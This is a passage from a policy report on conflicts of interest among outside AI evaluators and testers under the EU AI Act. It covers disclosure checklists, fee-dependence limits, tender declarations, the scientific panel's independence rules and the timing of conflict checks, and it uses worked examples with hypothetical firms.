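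AEF-1 bars control and results-dependent pay, but it handles most other ties through disclosure, so its value depends on whether evaluators have to disclose the right things. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the checklist misses several obvious ties. One question covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the provider or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the provider last month, has just finished consulting for it or is holding a job offer from it could truthfully answer no.

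Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps in the checklist with a hypothetical founder who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation firm. Their father has invested in the AI company, and his charity funds the evaluation firm. While the founder is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there. No specific question in the checklist would catch any of these ties.

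Some of his other examples are real. One person who worked on METR's November 2026 review of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and was credited for work on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his recent employment at OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

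None of this shows that the people involved were lenient. In the Anthropic case, Bak-Coleman's evidence comes from disclosures in METR's own review, so readers could learn about the job talks even though the checklist question did not prompt their disclosure. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is also broad enough to cover a job offer, but it lets the evaluator decide what is relevant, which a specific question would not. AEF-1 could easily fix this by adding a question about job offers and negotiations and setting a look-back period, as academic journals commonly do (*PNAS* uses 48 months).

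AEF-1's rule against control covers the provider under test but not its competitors, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that tests Anthropic without breaking that rule. The standard would still require the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shareholding. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in April 2025. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, Goodfire's investors have mixed interests, because they might benefit both from a harsh report on OpenAI and from keeping OpenAI as a customer. A possible middle course comes from American cardiology guidelines, which let a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing product join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

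### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their organisations, an arrangement known as embedding. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets a stricter test of independence than AEF-1's rule on control. Under the letter's conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, and the evaluator should have no "other significant commercial business" with them. The evaluator should also not accept a reward that depends on its findings.

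The restriction on other business would affect evaluators that also sell products. If a company building frontier models became a large customer of Watcher, Apollo Research's monitoring tool, Apollo would have to choose between that sale and an embedded role at the company. The letter does not define "significant", so a small sale might be acceptable.

The signatories also want companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, including by continuing their funding after an unflattering report. This is useful because limiting an evaluator's ties to a company does not protect the evaluator if the company can end the work in response to criticism. Many signatories lead or work for evaluation organisations that could win these contracts, although all signed in a personal capacity. Most of the proposals would be inconvenient for companies, so they read more like terms evaluators want to be able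 to insist on than like a sales pitch.

The AI Office is now considering what rules embedded evaluators need. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 invites proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. Its working definition involves "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The questions cover access, publication and the qualifications that embedded evaluators need beyond the baseline discussed in July, including whether there should be public tiers of qualification and whether a regulator such as the AI Office could grade evaluators. The Office says the workshop may also discuss cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators as safeguards for independence.

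Rotation addresses a problem that income limits do not. Someone who spends months beside Orrin's engineers may come to trust their explanations, regardless of who pays the salary. But rotation requires many staff. Apollo's work inside OpenAI is due to last four months. If an evaluator kept four people at one company continuously in four-month shifts, and nobody could return within two years, it would need 24 people over those two years for that client alone. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that Apollo had 15 to 20 staff and METR between 21 and 50. A shorter break, or rotating only the team leader, would be more realistic for firms of this size.

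### Notified bodies and yearly audits

The AI Act already contains a demanding test of independence, but it applies to a different group of assessors, called notified bodies. National authorities approve these organisations to check whether certain high-risk AI systems, such as some used for biometric identification, meet the Act's requirements. Under Article 31, a notified body must be independent of the provider whose system it assesses, the provider's competitors and any other operator with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top management and its assessors must not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They must also avoid any activity that could conflict with their independence of judgement, particularly consultancy.

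Article 31 would close the gap on competitors that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. It presumably lets a notified body serve rival companies, which is its ordinary business, but a rival's controlling stake would plainly be a problem. If the same rule applied to general-purpose models, it would also rule out some of the evaluators that AI companies now use. Goodfire, for example, is to monitor OpenAI's training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and help improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. That looks like taking part in development, even if the work is useful for safety.

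The rule for notified bodies sets no limit on income from one client, and providers still generally choose and pay the body that assesses them. Its strength is that a national authority must examine and approve the body before it starts work, then monitors it and can restrict or withdraw its status. An evaluator working under the Code of Practice needs no such approval, so the AI provider is the first to judge whether its own evaluator is independent. The AI Office's scores could give outsiders a second opinion, but a score alone would not provide the continuing supervision that notified bodies face.

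Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, instead requires large frontier AI developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The yearly requirement makes it harder for companies to avoid scrutiny by hiring nobody, but it also gives auditors the prospect of a fee every year, and so more reason to keep the client. A company might reasonably want the same firm to do its Illinois audit and its evaluation under the EU Code, since much of the evidence would overlap, but that firm would then depend on the company for two fees.

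### Limits on shares and staff

Brundage and colleagues propose that lead auditors of AI companies should hold no direct shares in the company they audit and should disclose indirect holdings. Other members of the audit team could hold shares if they disclose them. The researchers do not propose a complete ban because many experts on advanced AI have worked for the companies that build it and were partly paid in shares. Many of those companies are also still private, so former employees may be unable to sell their shares quickly.

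Indirect holdings need separate treatment because an ordinary pension fund may own a small part of several companies that develop AI or invest in it, and banning such funds would exclude almost everyone with savings. A tester with a large direct holding in Orrin has much more at stake, but the proposed rule would still let them work on the evaluation in a junior role. That exception is hard to defend when the tester writes the prompts that determine whether a dangerous ability shows up. It would be safer to base the limit on influence over the result than on job title.

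The researchers also recommend a cooling-off period for staff who move between AI companies and audit firms, in either direction. If a long break would exclude too many people, they suggest letting a recent employee do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor instead of leading the audit. They recognise that the lead auditor could then become a front for the subcontractor. Requiring lead auditors to sign their findings might help, because it has improved results in financial auditing. Identifying in the report which conclusions rest on the former employee's work would also help.

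### Working out fee dependence

Brundage and colleagues say a firm should also avoid material dependence on one client, meaning that it earns enough from that client for an observer to reasonably doubt its independence. Other fields, such as financial auditing, typically set this limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. The researchers decline to pick a figure for AI, but they suggest that a higher limit might be needed because so few companies build frontier models that evaluators may struggle to stay below 10% or 15%.

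For example, an evaluator that earns €4.0 million a year, including €0.5 million from provider A, has a fee dependence of 0.5 ÷ 4.0, or 12.5%. This is within a 15% limit but over a 10% one. Suppose provider A also gives the evaluator free credits for its models, which would cost €0.3 million at the normal price. If the credits count as income, they are added to both the amount from A and the total, and the share rises to 0.8 ÷ 4.3, or 18.6%, which is over both limits.

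| What counts | From provider A | Total | Share | 10% limit | 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fees only | €0.5m | €4.0m | 12.5% | Over | Within |
| Fees and credits at the normal price | €0.8m | €4.3m | 18.6% | Over | Over |
| Fees and credits valued at €0.1m | €0.6m | €4.1m | 14.6% | Over | Within |
| Client fees only, if €1.5m of the income is grants | €0.5m | €2.5m | 20.0% | Over | Over |

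The third row assumes that the credits cost provider A only €0.1 million to supply, and that the rule uses this cost rather than the normal price. The evaluator then passes the 15% test, even though it receives the same credits. The fourth row follows the wording used in other fields, where the benchmark is a share of fees rather than of all income. This choice matters a great deal in AI evaluation because philanthropic grants support many of the leading organisations. Grants reduce an evaluator's need for A's money, so leaving them out exaggerates its dependence. But a large grant that ends next year offers only temporary protection.

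A rule on credits should distinguish between their uses. If the evaluator spends all €0.3 million of credits testing A's model for A, it gains little beyond the ability to do the job. If it can use them for its own research, they replace money it would otherwise have to find. They should then count at the normal price, which better measures what the evaluator would lose if A withdrew them. With the credits counted this way, the evaluator would need about €1.03 million of new income from elsewhere to get back to 15%, or it could limit the credits to roughly €118,000.

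Yearly audits could make such a limit harder to meet. If provider A also hired this evaluator for its Illinois audit at €0.6 million, the evaluator would receive €1.1 million in cash from A out of a total of €4.6 million, or 23.9%, before counting any credits.

### Limits, scores and judgement when evaluators are scarce

A percentage limit is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it can misjudge firms. An evaluator funded entirely by fees from AI providers would need at least seven clients to meet a 15% limit and ten to meet a 10% limit. If the six companies that signed the September pledge paid it equally, each would account for 16.7% of its income, and the evaluator would fail the test even though it could survive losing any one of them.

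An evaluator paid equally by seven AI companies would stay within the limit, because each would account for 14.3% of its income. But all its income would still come from AI companies, and it might avoid a finding that would embarrass the whole industry. A large consultancy would also stay well within the limit, because €5 million from provider A is only 0.5% of an income of €1 billion. But the partner who runs its AI testing might get a bonus because of that contract. Applying the limit to the business unit as well as the firm would catch this. METR would show no fee dependence, even though it relies on access to unreleased models.

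The strongest practical argument against strict limits is that too few evaluators would remain. Brundage and colleagues estimate that probably only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI, concentrated in a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. They doubt that existing organisations could immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the most thorough kind of audit. An accounting firm new to the market may have few ties to AI companies, but it will probably have to recruit from the same small group of specialists or hire them as subcontractors.

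Because of this scarcity, a stricter test of independence makes it easier for a provider to claim under the Code of Practice that it searched and found nobody who qualified. A provider might even create the shortage by giving consulting work to every firm with the right skills and then pointing out that they all have a conflict. The public would then get no external evaluation instead of a somewhat dependent one.

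The shortage of skilled testers does not justify every exception that evaluators or providers might want. Rules can ban payment that depends on results and provider control of an evaluator's board outright, because neither increases the supply of testers. A ban on negotiating for a job with the company under test is only slightly more of a burden, since the person can postpone the talks or leave the project. The shortage best justifies exceptions for fees and past employment, which often come with the experience that makes an evaluator useful.

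Those ties are better judged case by case than by a single number. An official could ask whether the €0.5 million from provider A is a final payment or the first instalment of a renewable contract, whether A could cancel at will, and whether the evaluator has other work for the same staff. But the provider is a poor choice of judge when it has already picked the evaluator it wants, and officials who decide each case privately could treat similar firms differently without anyone noticing.

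A workable rule could use the percentage to trigger closer examination. In the example, the evaluator would cross a 10% threshold on fees alone, so it would have to disclose its income from A, the value and use of the credits, and any contracts due for renewal. The AI Office could then score its financial independence and publish a short explanation. If the score was poor, the provider would have to look for a more independent evaluator. If the provider found none, it should still have to commission the evaluation, state the conflict at the front of the report, and give the evaluation less weight when deciding whether the model was safe to release. This would require a change to the Code, because the present exception lets a provider whose search has failed proceed without any external evaluator.

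## Declarations on honour, commitment letters and experts' declarations of interest

When the AI Office buys tests itself, it can pick a firm that the AI provider did not choose, but it must still find out who else pays that firm. It learns this mainly from what bidders and experts declare about themselves. A declaration on honour is a signed statement that a bidder meets the conditions of a tender, and the buyer accepts it at first without proof. In a commitment letter, a subcontractor or other supporting firm promises to make its resources available to the bidder. Individual experts who advise the Commission on AI fill in a declaration of interests, which lists their recent posts, research funding and investments.

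### The AI Office's safety tender

In 2025 the AI Office looked for contractors to help it monitor AI providers and assess the risks of general-purpose models. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety* (EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0032), divides the work into six lots, which different bidders can win. Five lots each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, loss of control over AI, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. The sixth covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gave the total value as €9.08 million before the tender opened, while licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a Romanian listing of the July notice, gave €9.33 million.

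In each of the five risk lots, the contractor holds workshops with the AI Office to identify how a model could cause harm and what level of ability should raise concern. It adapts public tests and writes new ones that stay private to the Commission. It also briefs the Office on new models and incidents and, on request, does harder work such as red-teaming or uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something dangerous.

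A contractor that depended on Orrin might set a lenient threshold. It would also know the Commission's private tests, which would be very useful to Orrin before a release. An evaluator could therefore harm the Commission's work by advising a customer, even if its own reports were fair.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and red-teams models, leads the consortium that won the first lot, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). Its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, which works on AI governance and risk modelling. The subcontractors are GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for building tests. The work will take three years. FAR.AI will also do red-teaming as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot.

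The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks, which runs to the end of 2028. It had already helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice. This ties it to the Commission rather than to an AI provider, so it would matter mainly if the Commission asked Technopolis to judge how well the Code works.

SecureBio comes closer to Larkfield's position. SecureBio (2026) says it will supply existing biological tests, write new ones and compare AI models' performance with that of human experts. Its fees from some AI companies need not have disqualified it. But the Commission generally treats bids as confidential, so outsiders cannot see what SecureBio declared or what safeguards the Commission wanted.

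### What a bidder has to sign

The European Commission's *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* sets out detailed conflict rules. DG CNECT, the department that ran the safety tender, wrote these specifications for a different contract, EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095, to build one chatbot that explains the AI Act and another that explains the Digital Services Act. Both tenders come under the same budget law, but their clauses may differ, so FAR.AI and its partners may have signed different forms.

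| Paper | Who signs | What the signer states | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on honour | A representative of each involved entity | The firm is not in an exclusion situation and meets the selection criteria | Accounts, project lists and CVs with the bid; documents on exclusion usually only from the likely winner |
| Declaration on conflicts | Representatives of the bidder and declared subcontractors, and each proposed team member | The signer has no professional conflicting interests, or has the ties and safeguards described | None specified |
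| Commitment letter | A representative of the subcontractor or supporting firm | The firm will put its resources at the bidder's disposal | For a supporting firm, evidence that it has the resources |

An "involved entity" is a sole bidder, a member of a group that bids jointly, a subcontractor that the bid must identify, or another firm whose capacity the bidder relies on, such as a sister company that lends it staff. A bidder must identify a subcontractor if it relies on that firm to meet the minimum requirements, or if the firm's expected share of the contract is above 15%. If the safety tender used the same rule, SecureBio would be an involved entity as a group member, but GovAI would be one only if it met one of the two conditions for subcontractors.

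Three subcontractors with 15% each could do 45% of the work without the bidder having to identify any of them. The bidder still has some reason to name its specialists, because the Commission scores the proposed team's qualifications.

Whether a firm is a partner or a subcontractor also affects what happens if a tie comes to light after the deadline. The Commission normally rejects a joint bid if the group's membership changes before the contract is signed. It makes exceptions for takeovers and for members that turn out to be under sanctions, ineligible to bid or in an exclusion situation, but not for members with a professional conflicting interest. A bidder can replace a subcontractor if the Commission agrees in writing. A consortium that is unsure whether one specialist's customers create a conflict is therefore safer with that specialist as a subcontractor than as a partner.

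### The declaration on honour

The declaration on honour mostly covers a firm's record and capacity. The signer states that the firm is not subject to any of the grounds for exclusion in EU budget law, such as insolvency, unpaid taxes, fraud or grave professional misconduct. Bidders also declare that they drew up their bids independently, but this means only that they did not coordinate with rival bidders, so a firm that earned all its income from Orrin could truthfully sign.

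The Commission first checks the declaration against the EU's database of excluded and risky firms. It usually requires documents only from the likely winner, though it can demand them from any bidder at any point.

The Commission can fine a firm whose statement proves false, or exclude it from EU contracts. The declaration form of the EU's disease-control agency, ECDC (2022), lists "fraudulently or negligently misrepresenting information" among the grounds for exclusion, so a careless answer can count as well as a lie. It also lists trying to win EU money by exploiting an official's conflict of interests through misrepresentation. If Larkfield hid its head of sales' marriage to the official scoring the bids and took advantage of it, Larkfield could be excluded, in addition to the official being in breach. The diplomatic service's version, EEAS (2022), also has a section on unsettled matters,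 including disciplinary decisions that are not yet final.

The fines look small beside the fees at stake in AI testing. *Instructions to Tenderers*, for another EU-financed contract, caps them at 10% of the contract's value and lets the Commission publish the penalty. The maximum fine on a €1 million testing contract would be €100,000, while Larkfield earns €3 million a year from Orrin. Exclusion from public contracts would hurt a firm that depends on them more than one that sells mainly to AI providers. Publication might be the strongest deterrent, because clients have little reason to hire an evaluator known to have lied about its independence.

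### The declaration on conflicts

Bidders describe their professional conflicting interests in a separate form, Annex 7 to the chatbot specifications. Both the firm and each proposed team member have to sign it. The individual signatures are useful because managers may not know, for example, that a new tester advised Orrin two years ago.

The signers must identify past and present relationships with the largest online platforms and search engines, which have the heaviest duties under the Digital Services Act, and with their affiliates. The Commission presumes a conflict if an expert, employee or subcontractor working on the contract has worked for, advised or represented such a company, or sat on its board, in the three years before the bid. The bidder must then submit measures to limit the conflict and explain why they are good enough, whereas without the presumption the buyer would have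 to explain why an old consultancy threatened the work.

The presumption covers platforms but not AI providers, even though one of the chatbots explains the AI Act. A recent consultant to Google or Meta would trigger it because both companies own platforms of this size. A consultant to an AI provider without such a platform would not, though the bidder would still have to disclose the work if it might affect the contract. A buyer using this clause in a tender for model testing would need to add AI providers to the list.

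The buyer can check these declarations against the rest of the bid. To prove their capacity, bidders for the chatbot contract had to supply the team's CVs and list at least two similar projects from the previous three years, with dates, roles and the amounts invoiced. In AI testing, the same evidence would probably reveal Larkfield's work for Orrin, because that work is the best proof of its experience. If Larkfield declared no ties, the buyer could easily spot the contradiction. The Commission can also use public information when it assesses bidders, and AI providers often name their outside assessors when they release a model.

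Confidential work is harder to detect through declarations. If Larkfield's contract with Orrin had secrecy terms like OpenAI's, Larkfield might have to choose between breaking its promise to Orrin and giving the regulator an incomplete declaration. Evaluators could avoid this problem by insisting that every contract with an AI provider let them disclose the relationship and its value to public buyers. The person signing the declaration may also not know about the work, so a firm with a confidentiality policy as strict as METR's would need a signatory who could see the whole client list.

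### What a commitment letter promises

A commitment letter gives the buyer some assurance that a bidder can call on the specialists it claims to have. Under the chatbot specifications, the Commission will disregard "abstract commitments". If a bidder relies on another firm's technical skills, that firm must do the work that requires them, so a small bidder cannot name a well-known firm in its application and then use its own staff for that work.

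A commitment letter does not certify independence. Larkfield could promise two experienced red-teamers for 60 days and provide them, while the same two people spent the rest of the year working for Orrin. The Commission says it will look at any commitment letters when it examines conflicts. They can show which firm will do which task, but the buyer still needs the declaration on conflicts to learn who that firm's customers are.

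A commitment letter can also be evidence that an evaluator depends on the company it is testing. Suppose an evaluator was too small to meet the minimum turnover and relied on the accounts of its main investor, Orrin. Orrin's letter would show that the bidder had sound financial backing, and that this backing came from the company whose model it would evaluate. The Commission can require a firm that lends financial capacity to sign the contract or guarantee its performance, which would tie Orrin still more closely to the evaluation of its own model.

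### A subcontractor with a 10% share

Suppose a firm called Brackley bids for a €1 million contract to test Orrin's newest model. The terms follow the chatbot specifications, with AI providers in place of platforms. Brackley plans to give Larkfield 10% of the work, worth €100,000. Larkfield earns 30 times that amount every year from its contract with Orrin.

If Brackley is experienced enough to qualify alone, it does not have to identify Larkfield. Larkfield then provides no commitment letter, and provides a declaration on honour only if the buyer asks for one. Larkfield still must not have a professional conflicting interest that could harm the work, because that condition applies to all subcontractors, even those a bidder need not identify.

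It is less clear whether Larkfield must disclose its conflict in writing. Only "declared" subcontractors must sign the conflict form, but the specifications also require subcontractors in general to disclose such interests. The safer reading is that Larkfield must disclose its work for Orrin whatever its share. Either way, any Larkfield testers named in the proposed team would have to sign the form themselves.

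Larkfield's disclosure would name Orrin, describe the red-teaming and state that the contract is still running. Testers would add any work they had done for Orrin in the previous three years. Because the terms presume a conflict, Larkfield or Brackley would also have to propose safeguards, such as using only testers who have never worked on Orrin's models. The specifications require bidders to identify relationships but not to state what those relationships are worth, so unless the buyer's form includes a question about money, the buyer might never learn that Orrin supplies 40% of Larkfield's income.

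If Brackley needs Larkfield's past projects to reach the minimum level of experience, however, it has to identify Larkfield whatever its share, even 2%, and supply Larkfield's commitment letter and declarations. This will often happen in AI testing, where firms hire specialists for their track record.

The 15% threshold works worst when an experienced bidder hands a small but sensitive task to a firm with a conflict of interest. Larkfield's €100,000 might pay for every attempt to get past Orrin's biological safeguards. A better rule for model testing would require a conflict declaration from everyone who designs, runs or interprets the tests or sees unpublished results. A translator or a company that rents out meeting rooms would not need to sign.

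### The scientific panel

The AI Office also gets advice from a scientific panel, which the AI Act created to support enforcement. The panel can alert the Office to systemic risks, and it advises on testing methods and on which models to classify as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the appointment of the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, for two-year terms.

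Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members of the scientific panel must not, during their term, be employees of a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) applied the ban from the date of a candidate's application and left out that qualification. Taken literally, the call would exclude anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription, so the regulation's wording is more sensible.

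This ban is stricter than the rule for bidders because it covers all AI providers, not just those whose models are relevant to a particular contract. Larkfield can work for Orrin and still bid if its safeguards satisfy the buyer, but a panel member could not take a consulting contract with Orrin that might affect their judgement. The difference is easier to justify because the Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified experts for the panel but has few firms to choose from for testing. However, the panel rules have no cooling-off period, so someone could leave Orrin one day and apply the next, whereas the chatbot tender would presume a conflict for three years after a job at a large platform.

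The declaration of interests covers employment, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal representation over the past five years for any organisation with an interest in the panel's field. It also covers seats on decision-making bodies and voting roles on scientific advisory boards. Applicants must report monetary and non-monetary support that they or their research institution received, which should include free model credits. They must also list current investments above a set value.

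Members must declare relevant circumstances of close family members, which the form defines as a spouse, children and parents. In Bak-Coleman's example of the founder who gives his shares to his sister, the father's investment would have to be declared, but the sister's shares and job offer would fall outside the definition. The form also covers any interest that people could reasonably perceive as compromising, so a careful applicant might declare the sister's interests anyway.

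Bidders declare that they have no conflict of interest, or explain how they will control any they have, and only the buyer sees what they wrote. Panel members declare their interests, and the European Commission publishes these declarations with the members' biographies in a single document on the panel's web page, so a journalist, an AI provider or a rival researcher can look for omissions. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change. An applicant who leaves out the details of an interest faces rejection, and a member who breaks the independence rules can be removed from the panel. The regulation does not mention fines.

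### Panel members whose employers test models

The ban on contracts with AI providers applies to the expert personally, but some experts belong to organisations that work for those providers. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, is on the panel, and OpenAI has an agreement with Apollo for testing inside the company. Because the agreement is between two organisations, it does not make Hobbhahn ineligible on the regulation's wording, although anyone who runs or co-owns an evaluator has an interest in its relations with its clients. Such an expert would have to report the post at the evaluator, but the form may not cover the evaluator's clients. Its question on institutional funding is about grants and other research support, and a fee for a commercial evaluation may be neither.

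Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, is also a member of the panel, which helps the AI Office develop its testing methods. The Office pays FAR.AI to develop some of them. The independence rule does not address this, because FAR.AI's tie here is to the Commission. An expert who builds tests for the Office may well be the best person to advise it, but should not judge whether those tests are any good.

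The Commission can deal with such cases when it assigns tasks. For each task it may appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors, and it has to take possible conflicts into account. A conflict would do the most damage here, because each of the three people can shape the opinion. A formal alert about a model needs at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60, so nobody can issue one alone.

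The Irish Council for Civil Liberties argues in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that the panel's conflicts of interest are impossible to manage, because AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It also warns that providers could get decisions overturned in court if the panel is not objectively impartial, and cites a pharmaceuticals case in which this happened. A conflict could therefore help an AI provider even if the conflicted expert was harsh on it or had no effect on the outcome.

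The legal warning is the stronger part of this argument. "Impossible" goes too far, because the form reveals much institutional funding and the Commission can keep a member away from a particular file. But a professor at a large university may not know about every grant the university has received from an AI company, and money that reached a think tank through a foundation might not look like industry funding. The AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" potential conflicts, so the Office cannot just publish the declarations and leave readers to find the conflicts.

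### Experts who test models for the Commission

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate models. These experts can be panel members or other people, but they must meet the panel's basic criteria of expertise, independence from any AI provider, and an ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively.

It is unclear how this applies to the safety tender. The notice refers to Article 92 and includes red-teaming on request, so a contractor may do much of the practical work in an official evaluation. If contractors count as experts under Article 92, a firm that receives fees from any AI provider would struggle to meet the independence requirement. If they only assist the Commission's own evaluation, budget law applies, and the buyer can accept a firm with ties to providers if the safeguards are adequate. The notice describes the work as technical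 assistance, which suggests that contractors only assist. But a provider facing an unwelcome finding would have a strong incentive to argue that they are experts, so the Commission would be wise to record in each case who is evaluating the model and who is assisting.

When the Commission appoints a panel member to carry out an Article 92 evaluation, the implementing regulation requires it to assess whether the appointment could affect the member's ability to do a current panel task independently. If it could, another member takes over that task. For example, if a member is drafting an opinion on whether Orrin's model poses a systemic risk and the Commission then appoints her to test the model, it might reasonably pass the opinion to someone else.

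That check protects the panel's work, but the evaluation needs protection too. If the member had already warned publicly that Orrin's model was dangerous, a reassuring test result would embarrass her. Her declaration of interests might not reveal this, because she would have no tie to any AI provider. The Commission would have to rely on the broader requirement of objectivity to choose a different tester.

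Article 92 leaves the detailed arrangements, including how the Commission selects experts, to separate implementing rules. The Commission drafted procedural rules in 2026, but the draft is not binding, so anyone applying the rules should use the text in the Official Journal and check whether it requires experts to make a new declaration for each model they test. This matters because a general declaration made on joining the panel could omit a tie that is relevant only when a particular company's model is being tested.

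## When conflicts are checked

A declaration describes a firm's ties on the day of signing. An EU testing contract can run for three years after that, during which the firm may gain a new client, a new owner or a team member from an AI provider. The buyer's protection therefore depends on when it checks for ties and what it can still do about any it finds.

### From the bid to the end of the contract

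The first four rows of the table below follow the Commission's specifications for its two chatbots. The last two rows draw on a service contract that the European Commission (2025) signed for its environment department and a draft framework contract from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2024). Under a framework contract, the two sides agree on terms once and the buyer then places separate orders.

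| Stage | What the evaluator declares | What the buyer checks | What can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Exclusion, capacity and conflicts | Nothing yet | Everything, until the deadline |
| Evaluation | Further details, if the buyer asks | Declarations, CVs, past projects and public sources, in any order | Subcontractors, with written approval; partners only in two rare cases |
| Before the award decision | An updated exclusion declaration, if the buyer asks | Documents on the likely winner's record and capacity | As above |
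| Signature | Nothing new | Overdue debts to the EU | The named firms carry over into the contract |
| During the work and at each order | Any new conflict, as soon as possible | Whether the contractor's remedy is good enough | New subcontractors need approval; under a framework contract, the buyer can withhold orders |
| End of contract | Nothing | Nothing | Confidentiality duties continue |

The Commission can run its checks in the order it thinks most appropriate, and it stops work on a bid once it finds a reason to reject it. A buyer that checks for conflicts last only has to check the leading bid. But by then the committee has a favourite, and it has scored a team that may never do the work. Suppose Brackley deals with Larkfield's conflict by keeping Larkfield's two best testers away from Orrin's model. The committee should then score Brackley's team without them, which it can do only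 if it has already read the conflict declarations. Few firms are likely to bid for this work, so reading all the declarations first would take little time.

A bidder can reuse an exclusion declaration from an earlier Commission tender for up to a year if nothing has changed. EMSA's *Declaration of honour on exclusion criteria and selection criteria* (2023), a form from the EU's maritime safety agency, limits this reuse to exclusion, so every involved entity has to answer the question on conflicting interests again for each tender. This makes sense because a firm's tax record is the same for every tender, while Larkfield's work for Orrin matters only in some.

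Before the award decision, the likely winner supplies proof such as court records and tax certificates. Nobody issues a certificate of independence, so this step does little to test the conflict declaration. The buyer could also request a list of the winner's AI clients and what each paid.

Months can pass between the bid and the signature. The Commission checks at signature whether the winner owes the EU money, but the specifications do not mention a second conflict-of-interest check. The contractor must report new conflicts only during the period of performance. If Larkfield signed a new contract with Orrin during those months, the buyer might not hear of it. EMSA's form closes this gap by requiring signers to report any change in their declared situation immediately.

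Once the work starts, the contractor must report in writing any situation that could amount to a conflict, and must act at once to resolve it. It must also pass these obligations on in writing to its staff and subcontractors. The buyer can check the remedy and set a deadline for a better one. EDPS's draft adds a stronger power: the buyer may refuse to place any order until the contractor has resolved the conflict. Signing the framework contract does not oblige the buyer to order anything, so it can check for conflicts again before each order and decline to place it. The environment department's contract covers all the work from the start, so it has no such clause.

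The duty to report conflicts ends when the work ends. The duty of confidentiality lasts longer, so Larkfield could not lawfully use the Commission's private tests in later work for Orrin. But it could start working for Orrin the day after it finished its work for the Commission, with testers who remember the tests. A buyer that wants a cooling-off period has to write one into the contract.

### Why late discovery is costly

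Until the deadline for bids, a consortium that discovers a conflict can drop the partner concerned or give it different work. After the deadline, a consortium that drops a partner would normally lose the bid. There are exceptions for takeovers and barred partners, but the consortium must still have the required capacity, and the change must not affect how the Commission scores the bid.

Those exceptions don't cover professional conflicting interests, because the specifications treat them as a lack of professional capacity and not as a ground for exclusion. Oddly, a consortium could save its bid by dropping a partner convicted of fraud, but it could not drop a partner whose only problem was a current contract with Orrin. Some strictness is reasonable, since a bidder that could swap partners after the deadline might use the chance to improve its bid. That concern hardly applies to a consortium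 that drops a partner without replacing it.

The exception for barred partners might cover a partner that hid its conflict, because misrepresenting information about the selection criteria can be grave professional misconduct. But EMSA's form requires a final judgment or administrative decision for that ground, and nobody is likely to obtain one during a tender.

The takeover exception would not help if Orrin bought one of the partners. The successor would have a worse conflict of interest, and the group would still have to meet the selection criteria. If Orrin bought only a large block of shares, the partner would probably remain the same legal entity, so the group's membership would not change and only the conflict rules could cover the problem.

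Before it approves a change of subcontractor, the Commission checks that others will take over all of the departing firm's tasks and that the bid's score will stay the same. A red-teaming firm whose CVs earned many of the bid's points may therefore be nearly as hard to replace as a partner. A bidder with doubts about a specialist firm would do better to propose safeguards in the original bid, because moving that firm's tasks to someone else later could count as altering the bid.

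If a conflict is found after signature, the contractor can bear much of the cost. The Commission's 2025 terms let it claim damages of 0.3 times the order's average daily value for each day of delay. If Brackley had a €100,000 order due in 60 days, it would owe 0.3 × (€100,000 ÷ 60), or €500, a day. A three-week delay to find and brief new testers would cost it €10,500.

The buyer loses more if the conflict is discovered after the tests. It may have to repeat them, by which time Orrin may have updated the model, and Larkfield will already have seen the private tests. The two sides can also make only limited changes to the contract to address the conflict, because an amendment must not alter the original conditions of the tender or treat bidders unequally.

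### The Defence Fund inquiry

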